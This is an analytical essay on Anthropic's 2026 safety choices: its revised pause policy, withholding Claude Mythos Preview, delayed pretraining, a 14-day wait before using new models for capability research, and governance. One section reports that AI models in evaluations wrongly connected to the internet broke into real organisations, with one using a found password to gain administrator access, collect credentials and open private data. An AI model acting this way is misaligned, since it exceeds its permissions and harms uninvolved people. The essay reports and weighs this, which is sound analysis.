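The case for the change is that less careful rivals carry on when one company stops, so the public may be no safer. Amodei (2026) made a related argument in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

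The obvious objection is that the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when a pause would hurt it most. Amodei also wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a few months is not a significant lead, the policy will hardly ever require a pause.

Amodei's essay does contain a looser promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei didn't explain how the company would discover this or why it would then stop. The new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe rather than on test results, which were supposed to trigger the pause under the 2023 policy.

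Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. He took this as a sign that the company would, if it had to, give regulators one document and work from another. His suspicion is about future conduct, but having two frameworks makes it harder for outsiders to know which rule would hold back a model.

The change is also a rough test of the critique. If the written rule had been the main cause of delay, Anthropic should have become less willing to wait after February. Instead, it announced several delays, so executives must have had other reasons to wait.

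### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsigned article hostile to Amodei, reports that Anthropic called the model too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic instead used the model with partners to find and close security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

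On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, to the public. People outside the partner group therefore waited six to ten weeks for a comparable model, depending on which day in April we count from.

Review could have delayed the release by those weeks at most. Mythos Preview already worked well enough for the partners, so safety is the best explanation for withholding it. But a few partners need far less computing power than millions of customers do, and Anthropic may not have been ready to serve everyone in April.

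The wait gave the partners time to repair other software, so that an attacker who later got hold of a similar model would find fewer security holes. A delay like this can reduce harm even if nobody changes the model. In most of the delays at other companies, engineers used the time to repair the product itself.

Amodei has claimed that holding back the Mythos models probably cost Anthropic much of its lead over rivals, which he put at several months, according to a Reuters report quoted by Freedom Bunker. He has an interest in stressing the sacrifice, but a delay of six to ten weeks would be a large part of a several-month lead.

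Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement. On 9 November it made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available and restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. It has set no date for giving anyone else access to a Mythos model.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic announced on 30 July that staff reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs had discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reported. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

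More details came out in October, when Anthropic filed for its initial public offering (IPO). Four models had reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The tests involved an outside partner, and an error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

One of the four, an early version of a model, kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of someone else's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Anthropic said it had informed everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

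The company suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings for training. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic put the training pause at several weeks. It is unclear when the evaluations resumed.

Suspending a safety test delays a launch if the company won't release the model without the result. Otherwise, the launch goes ahead and the company knows less about the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about three weeks after the August post, so the interruption didn't stop its releases for long.

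Critics could fairly use this episode against safety testing, since the tests caused the damage. But it doesn't support the claim that testers gain by blocking products, because Anthropic stopped the testers' own work along with some of the training.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei first called for a slower pace on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough, because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. It said developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

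He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and the industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed on its own to only the first of these.

The November essay explains this reasoning further. Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that this probability is fixed, like a throw of dice.

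Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies will copy, because one careful company isn't enough if its rivals are careless. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

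Amodei's claim is also about careers, but it differs from the critics'. If he is right, caution helps a company hire good people, so an employee who improves its safeguards also helps the business. His only evidence in the essay is his own experience. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but he admits that by staying ahead it also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate. They disagree mainly about how much safety a careful company can achieve, and evidence about launch dates can't resolve that disagreement.

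### What Anthropic postponed

In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reported that by 30 November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and that some launches had slipped as a result. These classifiers are software that tries to detect when somebody is using a model for something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack.

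None of the reports names a postponed model. Fable 5.2 had been released to the public only three weeks earlier, so either the pause began after that or it covered only some models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* supports the latter, since it describes the company as delaying the release of "some" of its frontier models. Fable 5.2 may itself have been delayed. Without a model's name and its original planned release date, nobody outside the company can measure the delay.

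Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Smaller research projects continued, and customers kept access to the models already on sale.

He called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. ABC News quoted him as saying the aim was "a higher standard of safety". Anthropic planned to use the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

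Some of the work was engineering. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* described restricted groups of computers for the most sensitive models and a project to replace outside software with in-house code. Anthropic was also improving the data and simulated tasks it uses for training. It had begun to assess important new training methods before using them, checking whether they were safe and whether staff could monitor the resulting models.

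Part of this had been public for about a month. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV called this a pause in training a flagship model, but the filing described a delay in starting.

The October and November announcements probably refer to the same delay, since the lengths and purposes given are similar. In that case, Anthropic decided on it before its shares began trading on 19 November. If there were two delays, they total at least ten weeks.

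The filing mentioned only theft, but the essay also mentioned alignment. Anthropic may have widened the work during November, or it may have chosen the reason that suited each audience, since protecting intellectual property reassures investors and better alignment reassures people who worry about losing control of AI.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but staff can use it for safety work as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

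Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. He called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. He also asked Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

The rule doesn't delay the release of the new model, since staff can prepare it for customers during the wait. The rule can delay the model after that, but usually by less than the wait, because researchers can keep using the older model.

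Example (invented):

A company needs 20 weeks to develop its next model when its researchers have help from its newest one, and they work half as fast with the older model.

If they must wait two weeks before using the newest model, they do one week's worth of work in that time, so the next model takes 21 weeks instead of 20.

If they must wait 12 weeks, they do six weeks' worth of work in that time, and the next model takes 26 weeks.

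The more a new model speeds up research, the more progress is lost by waiting to use it. The rule therefore slows research most when self-improvement is closest, which is its purpose. For now, a 14-day wait loses little progress if each new model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last.

### More than 100 people change jobs

In the months before the essay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users). By the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the first group's moves had no set end date.

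Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2 per cent of the company. They are probably a much larger share of the teams that build its models, and losing senior leaders could hurt those teams disproportionately.

In the interview studies of responsible-AI staff, some practitioners said their colleagues avoided this kind of work because other projects had more resources. At Anthropic, leaders of the most prestigious technical teams were moving into safety work. That suggests the work has higher status there, but not that anyone earns promotion by stopping a launch. The staff moved into this work to build safeguards, and it is unclear how many volunteered.

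The moves could also hide part of the delay caused by safety work, because a pretraining team that lost engineers to that work would seem to be late for unrelated reasons.

### Who made the decisions

Amodei announced the delays, and the reports on his essay describe no disagreement between him and the safety staff. The essay gives the company's position, so it would be unlikely to mention one. But Amodei published a long argument for going slower, so the safety staff can hardly have forced the delays on him.

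Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may have something close to a veto over training. Freedom Bunker reported that the officer signs off the risk assessments the company makes before training more powerful models. If the officer can refuse to sign and the chief executive can't overrule the refusal, this is a real veto. Neither condition is clear from the report, and nothing in it suggests that the officer refused to sign an assessment in November.

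The founders have most of the power above the staff level. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the IPO filing shows that they jointly control a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body and not a safety body.

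Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders to make Anthropic release its models faster. They can sell their shares, which would lower the price and make raising money more expensive. Amodei still has more freedom to accept a delay than a chief executive whom shareholders could easily replace.

Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, the outside experts Amodei proposed in September. Mowshowitz wrote that they, like those at OpenAI, had less access than employees, partly because the company wanted to protect its intellectual property. Amodei also wants a law that would let regulators block a model's release, or even its training or internal use. If Congress passed it, an outside agency would have the kind of veto that critics usually attribute to safety teams.

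### Why Anthropic waited

The delays probably hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei called them costly, and the company warned in its filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

Example (the 10 per cent gain and the loss from theft are invented):

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise weekly revenue by 10 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $775 million in revenue.

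At a company value of $1.3 trillion, a theft of the model's weights that reduced that value by a tenth would cost shareholders $130 billion. The delay would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of such a theft by 0.6 percentage points.

The six weeks of delay could therefore make business sense even to an executive with no interest in public safety. Anthropic could also afford them, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and the IPO raised another $81 billion.

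Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. One morning's trading can't show why the price rose. Investors may have approved of better security, or decided that six weeks hardly mattered, and the October filing had already given them notice of a delay. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and these could have raised the price by themselves.

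Anthropic's reputation gave it another reason to wait, because it recruits people by promising to be careful and so has much to lose from criticism that it is unsafe. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement saying Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

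Similar suspicions had followed earlier statements. In June, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and called on leading developers to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for its IPO. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. A delay can be real and still benefit the company. The reassignment of engineers and the later start date would be hard to fake for long in a company of 5,300 people.

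A shortage of computers could also explain a late start, though none of the reports describes one that prevented this run. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more, but a long-run need is weak evidence that a shortage was the obstacle in November. Anthropic was also setting up new secure computers for its most sensitive models, so in January it may have been waiting for equipment that it needed for both training and security. The company publicly gave security as the reason before the essay appeared.

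The delay may have freed some computers from pretraining a new model. These could serve customers or run other experiments instead, if their design and security allowed it. That would reduce the losses from waiting and make the decision to delay easier.

Freedom Bunker quoted a social media user who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the delay as moral restraint. Some critics think the company wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Like AI Central's essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the largest developers would use such rules to shut others out. Amodei had already defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in August, in what Kahn (2026) called a rare social media post.

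His proposals fit this accusation only in part. They would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company mainly seeking protection would be more likely to ask for a single national standard and a shield from lawsuits.

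A legal waiting period would also restrict Anthropic's own plans. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. A long wait would hurt such a company much more if it waited alone than if everyone had to wait. Anthropic therefore has a selfish reason to want a law, but it would have that reason even if it sincerely believed the industry was moving too fast.

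Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to wait. Constantin reported that, the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Anthropic's voluntary wait was 14 days, and Amodei wanted Congress to impose one four to six times as long on everybody.
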